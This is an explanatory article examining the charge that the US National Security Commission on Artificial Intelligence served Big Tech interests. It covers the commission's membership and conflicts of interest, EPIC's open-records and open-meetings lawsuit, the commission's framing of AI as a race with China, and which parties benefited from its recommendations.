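# The charge that the US National Security Commission on AI was a lobbying vehicle for Big Tech

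## The commission, its members and what it was accused of

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary federal body that advised the US Congress and the President on AI and national security. Congress created it in August 2018, and it closed in October 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, all of which sell, or want to sell, computing services to the Pentagon. Its final report, published in March 2021 and about 750 pages long, urged the US government to spend far more on AI to stay ahead of China. Critics, from privacy advocates to the populist right, objected that an industry with so much to sell should not have had such a large role in advising the government.

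### What Congress set up

The commission's legal basis was section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the yearly US defence law. It directed the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI and related technologies for the country's security and defence needs. Early briefing slides from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020), released after a records request, list the subjects Congress assigned, including American competitiveness, partnerships between government and business, research funding, the AI workforce and the sharing of training data. The list also includes the risks of military AI and the ethics of its use, but the instruction that governs the whole list is to advance the technology. So some of the enthusiasm that critics later found in the commission's advice was already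 in the law that established it.

Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) described the commission's other terms in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The commission had to submit three reports to the President and Congress and publish them, though it could add a classified annex. It received $10 million from the Defense Department's budget. The Secretary of Defense appointed two members, the Secretary of Commerce appointed one, and the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees appointed the other 12. Congress first gave the commission until October 2020 and later added a year.

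The commission's role was advisory. In a second ruling in the same case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Judge McFadden of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that its statutory duties were to review and to report. It could not issue binding decisions, and nothing suggested that it could compel testimony. It did not buy anything or award contracts.

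Its advice nonetheless had a direct route into legislation. The House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021) records a September 2020 hearing at which Representatives James Langevin and Elise Stefanik said they had sponsored 11 provisions of that year's House defence bill based on the commission's first batch of quarterly recommendations. Most of the 11 concerned the AI workforce. Stefanik had also introduced the bill to create such a commission in March 2018. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that most government reports go on a shelf and that this one did not, partly "because of who wrote it". He meant that as praise, but it is also why the commission's membership matters.

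### The fifteen members

Inside Defense, a trade publication, used congressional records to work out who appointed each member. The table combines those findings with the members' posts, mostly as the commission listed them in 2019.

| Background | Member and post | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Eric Schmidt (chair), former Google chief executive | Rep. Mac Thornberry (Republican) |
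| | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (Republican) |
| | Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (Republican) |
| | Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (Democrat) |
| | Andrew Moore, head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Department |
| Investment and defence consulting | Chris Darby, chief executive of In-Q-Tel | Sen. Mark Warner (Democrat) |
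| | Gilman Louie, partner at Alsop Louie Partners | Commerce Department |
| | Katharina McFarland, consultant and former Pentagon acquisition chief | Sen. Jim Inhofe (Republican) |
| Former officials | Robert Work (vice chair), former Deputy Secretary of Defense | Sen. Jack Reed (Democrat) |
| | Mignon Clyburn, former member of the Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (Democrat) |
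| | Jason Matheny, former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Sen. Richard Burr (Republican) |
| Research and universities | Steve Chien, Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| | Kenneth Ford, Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (Democrat) |
| | José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (Republican) |
| | William Mark, SRI International | Defense Department |

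Four serving executives plus Schmidt make five of the 15 commissioners, or a third. Calling Schmidt a "former" executive slightly understates his position, since the commission's 2019 fact sheet still listed him as a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Inside Trade's *National Security Commission on AI approves final report* (2021) described the membership as "largely composed of technology executives", but a third is not a majority, so this was an overstatement unless "technology executive" is defined very loosely.

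A wider count that includes Louie, McFarland and Darby does produce a majority, eight of the 15 commissioners. Louie was a venture capitalist who, according to Inside Defense, also sat on technical advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. *Commissioner Bios*, an appendix to the final report, lists McFarland as a board member of SAIC, a large government contractor, and an adviser to Raytheon's missile division. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund that Louie had once led.

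But the eight of 15 commissioners had ties to the defence technology business, which is different from Big Tech. A missile maker and a cloud company want different things from a Pentagon budget, and Darby's fund existed to serve the intelligence agencies. The count could also include Mark, whose division at SRI licensed its inventions and spun off companies such as Siri, and Work, who owned a defence consultancy. A category that broad includes most people who know the field.

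Four of the six House appointees came from the large technology companies, and Republicans chose three of those four. The six senators chose nobody from those companies. Warner first picked a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, and turned to Darby only after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. The Pentagon chose Moore, the fifth member of the technology group. He was still dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University when the Pentagon reported his appointment in November 2018, though Google had announced two months earlier that he would join the company.

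All four companies had a financial interest in how the Pentagon bought computing. Inside Defense noted that Catz and Jassy were joining the commission while their companies fought in court over a Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI). Under JEDI, the Pentagon would pay a single company up to $10 billion over ten years to store and process much of the military's data. Google dropped out of the bidding in October 2018. Oracle sued that December, objecting to the single-winner design and to some officials' ties to Amazon. Microsoft won in October 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave all four companies a share in a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

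Nearly all of that dispute fell within the commission's lifetime. The companies were fighting over who should get JEDI, which makes it hard to picture their executives acting together through the commission to influence that award. But they had every reason to agree that the government should buy more commercial cloud computing and more AI. If the commission served the companies at all, it more plausibly did so by enlarging the market than by steering a contract to one of them.

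### Three versions of the charge

"Lobbying vehicle" summarizes what the critics alleged and is not a quotation from any of them. It covers different complaints, which would take different evidence to settle.

One version of the charge is that the companies used the commission to lobby in disguise. The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, came close to this in a report that The Blaze summarised. The group pointed out that by the time Schmidt left Google's board, the company had at least 26 outside lobbying firms on its payroll and was spending close to $19 million a year. The Blaze's account also said his government chairmanships let him shape Pentagon technology policy. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *It’s time to remove policymakers from the pocket of Big Tech* also used Schmidt's advisory posts as its example, and called for vetting before anyone joined a proposed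 new AI commission. Both criticisms concern Schmidt and his access, and neither is evidence that Oracle or Amazon told its executive what to do.

Taken literally, this version fails on the law. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication to a covered federal official, on behalf of a client, about such matters as legislation, regulations or federal contracts. A lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one such contact, and who spends at least a fifth of the time worked for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. The Act exempts what public officials communicate in their official capacity. It also exempts communications made in the course of serving on an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), the law that makes such committees meet in public. Section 1051 made the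 commissioners federal employees, and McFadden's 2020 ruling placed the commission under FACA, so their work for it fell under both exemptions. (The government had argued in that case that FACA did not apply.)

The exemptions cover only the commission's work. A seat would not protect an executive who raised an employer's contract with a senator over dinner. Exemption from registering is also little evidence about influence, because a commissioner could press an employer's case in a drafting session without ever meeting the legal definition of lobbying. Supporting the charge in that everyday sense requires evidence that members carried their companies' requests into the commission's work.

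The second version of the charge is that the commission's membership tilted its advice towards industry, whatever anyone intended, so it requires no evidence of a plan. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2019) made this complaint on the day it sued the commission over closed meetings and records, describing the body as "dominated by representatives of large tech firms". "Dominated" is too strong for the five seats counted above, even though one was the chair's. EPIC put the point better in a later article, which said that the members' companies "regularly vie for defense contracts" and stood to profit. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* said that the corporate presence made it unclear whose values the final report represented. Testing this version means examining the advice and asking whether a commission with different members would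 have given it.

The third version of the charge is that particular members stood to make money from what the commission recommended. Critics have mostly meant Schmidt. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, for instance, reported that his private foundation made a $17 million investment in 2019, while he was chairing the commission and warning about China. This charge can be true of one member without being true of the other 14, and it can be true even if the commission's advice was sound. A conflict of interest usually means a private interest that could affect a public duty, whether or not it did.

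### The argument from expertise

The first reply to these accusations is that Congress chose the members and wanted people who build AI. Members of Congress did choose most of them. Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, complained that they would appoint 12 of the 15, and concluded that such a body could not belong to the executive branch. The companies did not appoint themselves, but each of the 12 lawmakers filled only one seat, so nobody was answerable for the overall mix. In its 2019 talking points, the commission based its claim to give "the best advice" on its bipartisan membership and oversight. That addresses concerns about party bias but not industry bias, since lawmakers from both parties had picked technology executives.

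On expertise, Chien told Defense One that the work needed academia, traditional defence contractors, technology companies and small businesses together. This was a good point, because by 2018 much of the leading AI research took place inside a few companies, and a panel without them would have known less about what the technology could do and what it cost to run.

The argument fits some members much better than others. Horvitz had been president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Moore had run one of the country's leading computer science schools. Catz came to Oracle from investment banking, and Jassy, who has a business degree, built and ran Amazon's cloud division. Both knew a great deal about selling computing at scale, which is useful to a government trying to buy it, but they knew it as sellers. Chien, Ford and Mark brought technical experience in AI without a giant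 cloud business behind them. No one came from a civil liberties group. When reporters asked about bias, Horvitz said the commission had consulted civil society organisations and academics, but being consulted did not give them a vote.

The conflict of interest became public on 1 March 2021, when the members voted on the final report at an open meeting. VentureBeat reported that Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts. Chapter 2, "Foundations of Future Defense", called on the Pentagon to build shared computing, data and software for AI and to adopt commercial technology faster. Chapter 11, "Accelerating AI Innovation", dealt with federal research money and a national computing infrastructure for researchers. The proposals in both chapters would create business for cloud companies. Horvitz told the meeting that he had also stayed out of developing recommendations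 on the government's relations with the private sector, to avoid a conflict or the appearance of one.

Amazon and Oracle had the same kind of interest in those chapters as Google and Microsoft. Yet VentureBeat named only Moore and Horvitz as abstaining, and it quoted Jassy urging Congress to consider the report and its recommendations deeply. Catz called the report a "wake-up call", and Schmidt said that winning in AI would take more money. The commission's press release, which Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reprinted, described the approval as unanimous. None of these accounts gives a tally by member and chapter, so it is not established how Jassy, Catz and Schmidt voted on chapters 2 and 11. They most likely voted yes. If so, Jassy and Catz, the two members who ran cloud businesses, voted on chapters from which Moore and Horvitz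 judged that they should abstain.

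## EPIC's lawsuit over closed meetings and records

The public learned of those abstentions because the vote took place at an open meeting. The commission held its first meetings in private in 2019. It opened later meetings to the public only after EPIC, a privacy group, sued it under two open-government laws.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it already holds. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies, such as the one for classified material. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), passed in 1972, covers panels that advise the executive branch, and its requirements apply even if nobody makes a request. A committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, let the public attend, keep detailed minutes and make its working papers available. The US Department of Justice's *Defendants'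 Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020) states that one purpose of the Act is to keep self-interest from influencing a committee's recommendations. The complaint about secrecy is therefore connected to the complaint about industry, though the two need different evidence.

### The closed meetings and the complaint

EPIC wrote to the commissioners in February 2019, a month before their work began in earnest, asking them to hold public hearings and issue no reports until the public had a chance to contribute. Later that month it asked the Defense Department, which funded the commission, for the commission's records. The department acknowledged the request within a week but refused to expedite it.

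According to EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), the full commission met in Arlington, Virginia, on 11 March and in Cupertino, California, on 20 May and 11 July. It gave no public notice of these meetings and acknowledged each one in a press release afterwards, nine days later in the case of the May meeting. It met again in Arlington in September, which EPIC worked out from a State Department schedule and a tweet by someone who had briefed the members. By then the commission and its working groups had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, but had published no agendas or minutes. Schmidt and Work did invite essays on set questions through *War on the Rocks*, a national security website. The commission's initial report was four pages long and came out more than five months late.

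The May and July meetings included classified briefings that would have been closed under any rules, and those in July covered counterintelligence threats. But FACA allows a committee to close part of a meeting for such reasons, and the commission had closed all of its meetings in full.

On 11 September EPIC sent requests under both laws to the commission itself. It sued 16 days later, naming the commission, Schmidt, the executive director Ylli Bajraktari and the Defense Department. FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, and these had not yet passed, but the commission had missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to expedite the request. Of the complaint's eight counts, three concerned FOIA and two sought to enforce FACA. The other three made the same demands as the FACA counts under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law for challenging what federal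 agencies do.

EPIC also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a case is decided, to speed up its FOIA requests. Judge McFadden refused on 16 October because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The hearing established that the commission was more likely than the Defense Department to hold the records, that no one else had a FOIA request pending with the commission, and that the commission had no system for handling requests. The government argued that the commission did not need one because FOIA did not apply to it. McFadden ordered both sides to argue first whether FOIA applied.

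### Why FOIA applied

In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2019), the government took up Trump's objection that a body chosen mostly by lawmakers could not belong to the executive branch. It argued that placing the commission there would raise a separation-of-powers problem, so the court should look past the statute's label to the power the commission actually had. The government said the commission had no power of its own, was "purely advisory in nature" and would disband soon after delivering its final report.

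The US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument on 3 December 2019. McFadden relied mainly on the wording of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch". Section 1051 created the commission "in the executive branch" and called it an "independent establishment", citing a definition that repeats FOIA's phrase. In 1990 an appeals court had held that very similar wording brought a nuclear safety board under FOIA.

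The same defence law created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a temporary body on cyber strategy, for which Congress wrote that FOIA "shall not apply". Congress included no such provision for the AI commission. McFadden took this as strong evidence that Congress knew how to grant an exemption and had not granted one to the AI commission.

He held that a court may choose a reading that avoids constitutional problems only when the text allows more than one reading, and that this text did not. The government's preferred test came from cases about White House staff, where disclosure could intrude on the President's daily work. That danger was hard to see here because the government itself had stressed that the President had no control over the commission.

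McFadden also declined to dismiss EPIC's claim that its requests deserved priority. He wrote that the public "might have little opportunity to influence" the final recommendations if the records stayed hidden until those recommendations were ready. On 27 January 2020 the commission agreed to expedite the request and released its first records.

### Why FACA applied as well

In December, according to EPIC (2019), McFadden ordered the two sides to argue the remaining question, whether the commission also had to open its meetings and publish its records. The court had already ruled against the government by holding that the commission was an agency, and the government now argued that an agency cannot also be an advisory committee.

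This was a respectable position. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020) cited "almost fifty years of unbroken precedent", beginning with a 1973 decision and including a formal Justice Department opinion of 1988. Its main objection concerned drafts and internal memos. FOIA's Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold them so that officials can deliberate freely, while FACA generally opens a committee's papers to the public. A body under both laws would have to treat the same draft as both protected and public.

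On 1 June 2020, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that federal law has two definitions of an agency. The older one, in the APA, covers bodies with "substantial independent authority", which courts have tied to powers such as making binding decisions. In 1974 Congress added a wider definition, for FOIA alone, that includes any "establishment in the executive branch". The commission met only the wider definition. The precedents either predated the 1974 change or did not consider it, so at most they showed that a body with real authority cannot be an advisory committee. A body that only reviews and reports can be one, and Judge McFadden thought the commission fitted FACA's definition "like a glove".

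He saw no contradiction over drafts, because FACA's rule on records is expressly subject to FOIA's exemptions. If the two laws did conflict over a particular document, the court could resolve it then. The other differences the government listed amounted to extra work. A body can comply with both FOIA, which covers existing records, and FACA, which applies going forward.

The government's second argument was that FACA excludes any committee made up wholly of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. The commissioners were federal employees, and the government called them permanent because they would serve for the commission's whole life. McFadden found that odd, since Congress had called the commission a "temporary organization". The regulation the government cited also defined a permanent position as one that the law does not designate as temporary. The members were not part-time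 in the legal sense either, because they had other jobs and met as a full commission every other month, which made their work "intermittent".

There was also a practical reason to be wary of this argument. McFadden quoted an appeals court's warning, from a 1993 case about President Clinton's health-care task force, that an agency could otherwise escape FACA by making ten private citizens government employees for two days. The AI commission was a more serious body than such a panel, but the same argument would have exempted any group of outsiders whom Congress put on the federal payroll temporarily.

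Congress also had a second chance to exempt the commission from FACA when it extended the commission's life in December 2019, but it did not. The same law did exempt an advisory board for the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy-satellite agency.

EPIC lost its three APA claims because the commission was not an agency under the older, narrower definition. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents, and the APA gives that consent only for suits against agencies in this narrower sense, so the court had no jurisdiction over those claims. Both sides had assumed that the commission qualified, partly because McFadden had suggested in December that it might meet the narrower test as well. In June he said that those remarks had not been part of his ruling, and he decided that it did not.

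Mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a legal duty, does not need that consent. EPIC had named Schmidt and Bajraktari in their official capacities. A court can grant mandamus only if the plaintiff has a clear right, the official has a clear duty and no other adequate remedy exists. The ruling that FACA applied satisfied the first two conditions, and the failure of the APA claims satisfied the third. McFadden held that EPIC was entitled to orders requiring the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

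### The case for confidentiality

The commission had good reasons for privacy. Its members discussed classified material, and people speak more freely about half-formed ideas when nobody will publish them. It also had only about 20 staff and a deadline. EPIC had asked for every document prepared for the commission or made available to it, which the government said would include travel and expense reports and delay the records that mattered. The law already made the commission's unclassified reports public. Congress had also exempted the Solarium Commission from both the open-meetings and open-records laws, so it evidently thought that a national security panel could sometimes do good work in private.

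The conference report on the 2019 extension, which explains the bill, said that the original aim had been a commission "with status as an independent entity". That gives some support to the government's constitutional argument, but it is not an exemption from the open-meetings and records laws, and Congress put none in the statute.

In October 2019 the government argued that the commission was not an agency because it only gave advice. By January 2020 it was arguing that the commission was not an advisory committee, because it was an agency and because its members were permanent employees. The second position responded to a ruling against the government, and lawyers are allowed to argue in the alternative. But if both arguments had succeeded, a federal body advising on billions of dollars of public spending would have been free of both laws. The need to protect secrets and drafts justifies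 closing some meetings and withholding some papers, but it does not justify failing to announce meetings.

### What the public got to see

EPIC lists 14 releases of records by the commission, one each month from January 2020 to February 2021. Five came before the FACA ruling, so the FOIA ruling was enough to start the releases. The Defense Department made two releases about the commission's setup and funding, and three other federal bodies released material that the commission had referred to them.

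The first release contained 105 pages, including an email exchange about a footnote in the commission's interim report that sharply criticised the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Large technology companies have an obvious interest in that subject. The commission blacked out the names, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange involved a company's executive, a member of staff or an outside expert.

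Later releases covered the commission's routine work. In April 2020, more than a year after the commission's March 2019 meeting, EPIC received papers from the full meetings of March, May and July 2019, along with the first material from the working groups. The release contained agendas, status reports, a draft of the preliminary report, a briefing on how to run an advisory commission, various outside reports, and an internal report on Chinese surveillance technology. One outside presentation recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and wearable sensors that measure how much employees talk to each other. The presentation gives some indication of whom the commission listened to, but it doesn't show that the commission endorsed these technologies.

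The records released between November 2020 and February 2021 bear most directly on the charge of lobbying. They included emails from Catz, Horvitz, Jassy, Moore and Schmidt, the five members from the large technology companies, and showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. EPIC's summaries name the senders but do not describe what the emails said. EPIC was a critic with every reason to publicise an executive pressing a company's case, so this omission is weak evidence in the commission's favour. It is weak because the commission redacted records throughout and because FOIA covers only records that an agency controls, which would not normally include messages between Jassy and colleagues on Amazon's own system.

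After the FACA ruling opened its meetings, the commission held a series of public ones, ending with the vote on the final report in March 2021. But it had issued its first quarterly recommendations in March 2020, before the ruling, and outsiders had been unable to watch the members agree on them. Those recommendations were behind the 11 provisions in the House defence bill. Since the provisions were mostly about the workforce, where the companies had less to gain than in cloud computing, this is a better example of the harm done by secrecy than of industry getting its way.

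The two sides settled in July 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that they filed on 6 July to end the case and that the court dismissed it the next day. EPIC (2021) said the settlement resolved its claim for lawyers' fees, and credited the case with forcing the commission to hold public meetings and release thousands of pages. EPIC was still unhappy with the commission's final report because it did not propose that Congress enact substantive limits on the use of AI.

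### What the court was never asked

Section 5 of FACA addresses industry influence. It says that a law creating an advisory committee should require a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view and should guard against inappropriate influence by any special interest. EPIC did not plead these provisions, which are the ones that match the charge about Big Tech. All five of its FACA counts relied on section 10, which covers meetings and records. EPIC's complaint described Schmidt's career at Google and noted that the commission had hosted its initial report on Google Drive, but EPIC did not ask for a ruling on either.

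EPIC had a strong claim about openness and was probably sensible to leave out a doubtful one about membership under section 5's balance rule. In a 1989 case about a food-safety committee that consumer advocates considered too close to industry, three appeals judges in Washington could not agree on whether courts can enforce that rule. A remedy would also have been awkward because a statute had given 12 lawmakers one seat each to fill.

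McFadden therefore made no finding on whether the companies controlled the commission or shaped its advice. His opinions quote a line from EPIC's complaint, that the commission had "operated almost entirely in secret", which critics could easily mistake for a judicial finding. His reasoning depended on the wording of the statutes and the members' terms of employment, so EPIC would have won on the same grounds if all 15 commissioners had been university professors. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on whether the redactions were proper, including those of names in the emails about European privacy law.

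## The race with China, the recommendations and who gained from them

No court has made a finding on industry influence, so the best evidence for such influence is the commission's advice. It published that advice in an interim report in November 2019, quarterly recommendations during 2020, and the final report in March 2021. Competition with China was a main theme from the start.

The commission wrote in its interim report that AI "cannot be separated from the emerging strategic competition with China". According to Nextgov's *Government Needs Investment, Cooperation on AI* (2019), the commission wanted more federal money for AI and closer cooperation with the technology industry. It also complained that federal research funding had returned to "pre-Sputnik levels", those from before the Soviet satellite launch of 1957.

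The interim report was also conciliatory in places. Fortune (2019) reported that the commission wanted the US and China to work together on standards for responsible AI. The commission also acknowledged warnings from American academics and businesspeople that visa and export controls aimed at China would hurt the US economy. Vice chair Work said in FedScoop's *China’s lead on some aspects of AI doesn’t mean it’s ahead ‘overall’* that the commission had tried not to keep "a scorecard" but wanted America to win whoever the competitor was.

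The final report was blunter. Its ninth chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, said the government "must embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Inside Defense noted that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China.

Schmidt gave varying accounts of how close the race was. In September 2020 he told the House Armed Services Committee that China was no longer a "near peer" in AI but a peer, yet later in the same hearing he said the US was already the global leader. At a second hearing, on 12 March 2021, he put the US "a little bit ahead but not very much", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). These answers are just about compatible, because by "peer" he meant a country within a year or two of the leader. Work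 told the second hearing that some of the intelligence on rivals had surprised him and that the commission had summarised it in a classified annex, which the public could not check.

### The argument against the race framing

Critics argue that large technology firms and defence contractors gain from the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. If the claim is true, AI spending becomes a matter of national survival and few politicians will oppose it. On this reasoning, the Pentagon cannot wait years for its usual purchasing process and should buy what companies already sell. Rules that slow those companies down start to look like help for China. Some of the people warning about China came from the technology firms and contractors that stood to gain.

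Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, made a version of this argument to Tech Policy Press. She described Schmidt, Work and the general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre as part of a coalition. She said some of its members had a strong interest in promoting Silicon Valley, and others were military people captivated by the idea that AI would solve their long-standing problems. If she is right, the two groups want the same thing for different reasons, and neither has to be lying.

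The writer Naomi Klein (2020), in *Screen New Deal*, extended the argument to the pandemic. She argued that Schmidt had been using the threat from China to call for heavy public spending on technology, and that much of the same programme then reappeared as a response to the virus. Proposing the same remedy for a different emergency gives some reason to suspect that the remedy came first, though a sincere believer in the technology would do the same.

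Schmidt, the commission's chair, supplied some of the best evidence for the critics by using competition with China as a reason to keep large technology companies large. At the House Armed Services Committee's March 2021 hearing, Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, asked him whether national security really required companies of such scale. Schmidt answered that winning the global competition "is going to require large companies". He also recommended that Congress regulate any conduct it disliked through the normal mechanisms, and said that this recommendation was his own and had nothing to do with the commission's report.

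The claim about regulation has weaker support. In an October 2019 email released by NSCAI (2020), the people drafting the interim report's footnote on European privacy law described it as restricting firms' ability to collect and share personal data without consent. EPIC also objected that the commission had called for greater "government access to data on Americans". But Gilman Louie, the venture capitalist on the commission, urged Congress at the March hearing to prioritize national data protection legislation, which fits poorly with the claim that the commission aimed to keep regulators away.

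### The "killer application" presentation

The records EPIC obtained included a set of slides, NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (May 2019), that seemed to show the commission admiring Chinese surveillance. Privacy International's *US body seeks mass surveillance as part of pandemic response* described the slides as the commission's draft programme for "China-style mass surveillance in the US". Whitney Webb, in OpEdNews' *How the National Security State is Using Coronavirus To Push Artificial Intelligence*, also treated them as the commission's own plan.

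Those readings are wrong about the slides' purpose. Private Internet Access' *Here’s how China has made mass surveillance a “killer application” for AI* gives the full phrase, "Mass surveillance is a killer application for deep learning", and places it in a section on the Chinese government as an early customer for AI companies. In technology, a "killer application" is a use so valuable that it creates a market, and the slide described how Chinese start-ups earned their first money. Elsewhere the author explained that China's blacklists "could become draconian" if officials linked their databases and let algorithms make the decisions.

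The document's author is unknown. The title slide reads "NSCAI Presentation" and gives no name. EPIC's case page calls the document an "internal report", but *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for EPIC, attributes it to an outside group. The outside group seems more likely, because the author writes in the first person ("My predictions") and some slides carry the heading of what seems to be a different talk, about "the next billion users". Neither detail is conclusive, and a staff member could have reused old slides.

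The commission did not adopt all the views in the slides. One slide argued for cooperation between the US and China on AI, and quoted Henry Kissinger's regret that the two countries had no way of discussing it as he had once discussed arms control with Russia. On surveillance, Work told the March hearing that Americans should look at how China used these technologies to see what they did not want. The commission's advice did resemble the slides' main business argument, which was that America still led in inventing technology but China adopted it faster, partly because its government was a willing buyer. The commission also wanted faster adoption, with the US government as a bigger customer, though not for mass surveillance.

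### Who gained from the recommendations

The final report contained more than 100 recommendations. The table covers the main ones that bear on the charge.

| Recommendation | Who stood to gain | Who stood to lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise federal AI research funding to $40 billion a year | Universities, AI companies, cloud providers | Taxpayers | Congress did not fund it at that level |
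| Buy commercial AI for the Pentagon where possible | Software and cloud companies | Makers of older weapons | The Pentagon bought more commercial AI, largely under existing law |
| Support American chip factories | Chip makers and their customers | Taxpayers | Congress funded it in 2022 |
| Restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China | Chip makers outside China | Toolmakers with Chinese customers | The US and its allies imposed controls by regulation |
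| Admit more skilled immigrants | Technology companies, universities, the immigrants | Some competing US workers | Congress dropped the main proposal |
| Add privacy reviews and audits | People whom government AI affects | Agencies and their suppliers | The White House adopted part of it |
| Decline to back a ban on autonomous weapons | Weapons and software makers | People at risk from the weapons' errors | The Pentagon kept its existing policy |

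The proposed spending is the critics' best example. Schmidt proposed up to $40 billion a year for AI research within about five years. Work said the Pentagon's share would be $8 billion, which left $32 billion for civilian research. Winters put total federal spending on AI research in 2021 at about $6 billion. The commission nonetheless called its proposal a "modest down payment", and VentureBeat reported that the commission envisaged spending hundreds of billions of dollars eventually.

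In May 2024, after the commission had ended, a bipartisan working group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer urged Congress to reach the commission's proposed level of at least $32 billion a year in civilian AI spending as soon as possible. One of the four was Martin Heinrich, the senator whom Warner had originally wanted on the commission. The group's document was a policy roadmap, not a bill, and by the end of 2025 Congress had come nowhere near that sum. Winters objected that the funding plans included no mechanism to stop the government from spending heavily on private AI vendors for little public benefit.

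Louie advised the Pentagon in a written answer to buy off-the-shelf products "whenever possible" and to develop its own only where the market had nothing suitable. This advice helps companies with products to sell, but federal law had favoured commercial products since 1994, so the commission was pressing the Pentagon to follow an old policy more vigorously. The advice also did not suit every defence contractor. Schmidt wrote that the Pentagon should get rid of a weapons system if equipping it with AI cost too much or did not work, which a company that builds ships or aircraft would not have asked for.

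Later contracts also went to companies without seats on the commission. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Of the four, only Google had an executive on the commission, and xAI was not founded until 2023. The commission's advice was good for the AI industry, but it was a poor way for Oracle or Amazon to gain an advantage over competitors.

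The proposals on chips fit the charge less well. Congress authorised subsidies for chip factories in January 2021, before the commission's final report, and provided about $52.7 billion for the industry in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. The largest awards went to Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, none of which had a member on the commission. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle buy many chips, so they gained indirectly from a more secure supply.

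Export controls hurt some American companies. Work recommended concentrating on a few "chokepoints", chiefly the Dutch and Japanese machines that print the finest circuits with ultraviolet light. The US rules of October 2022 went further by also restricting sales of advanced AI chips, which cost Nvidia business in China. Louie, a venture capitalist, wanted start-ups in sensitive fields to disclose Chinese and Russian investment to the government, which would mean more paperwork in his own industry.

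The companies did not get the immigration changes they wanted. The commission recommended visas for foreigners with doctorates in science and technology who passed security screening, and Schmidt complained to Congress that companies had been placing employees in Canada while they waited for American visas. In February 2022 the House passed a bill that would have exempted many such graduates from the caps on permanent residence, but negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled employees.

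EPIC has given two different verdicts on the safeguards. Its case page credits the commission with proposing assessments of the risks and effects of government AI, better privacy notices, an independent auditor, more power for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions. Winters wrote that the commission had paid "lip service" to privacy and accountability and had made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals. The case page contradicts that. EPIC's narrower complaint is better supported: the commission proposed procedures, and a task force to consider limits later, but no binding limits for Congress to enact immediately.

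The safeguards also fared worse than the chip subsidies. The White House budget office required agencies to assess the riskiest uses of AI in March 2024, and kept a version of that requirement when it replaced the rules in April 2025. But the commission had wanted to strengthen the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and in January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

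The commission sided with the Pentagon against campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons. Work told Congress that policy already required "appropriate human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon kept that standard when it revised the policy in January 2023. The commission did support one firm limit, that machines should never have authority to order a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Refusing a ban helped companies that make drones and targeting software, but the US military also opposed a ban for its own reasons.

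### The National AI Research Resource

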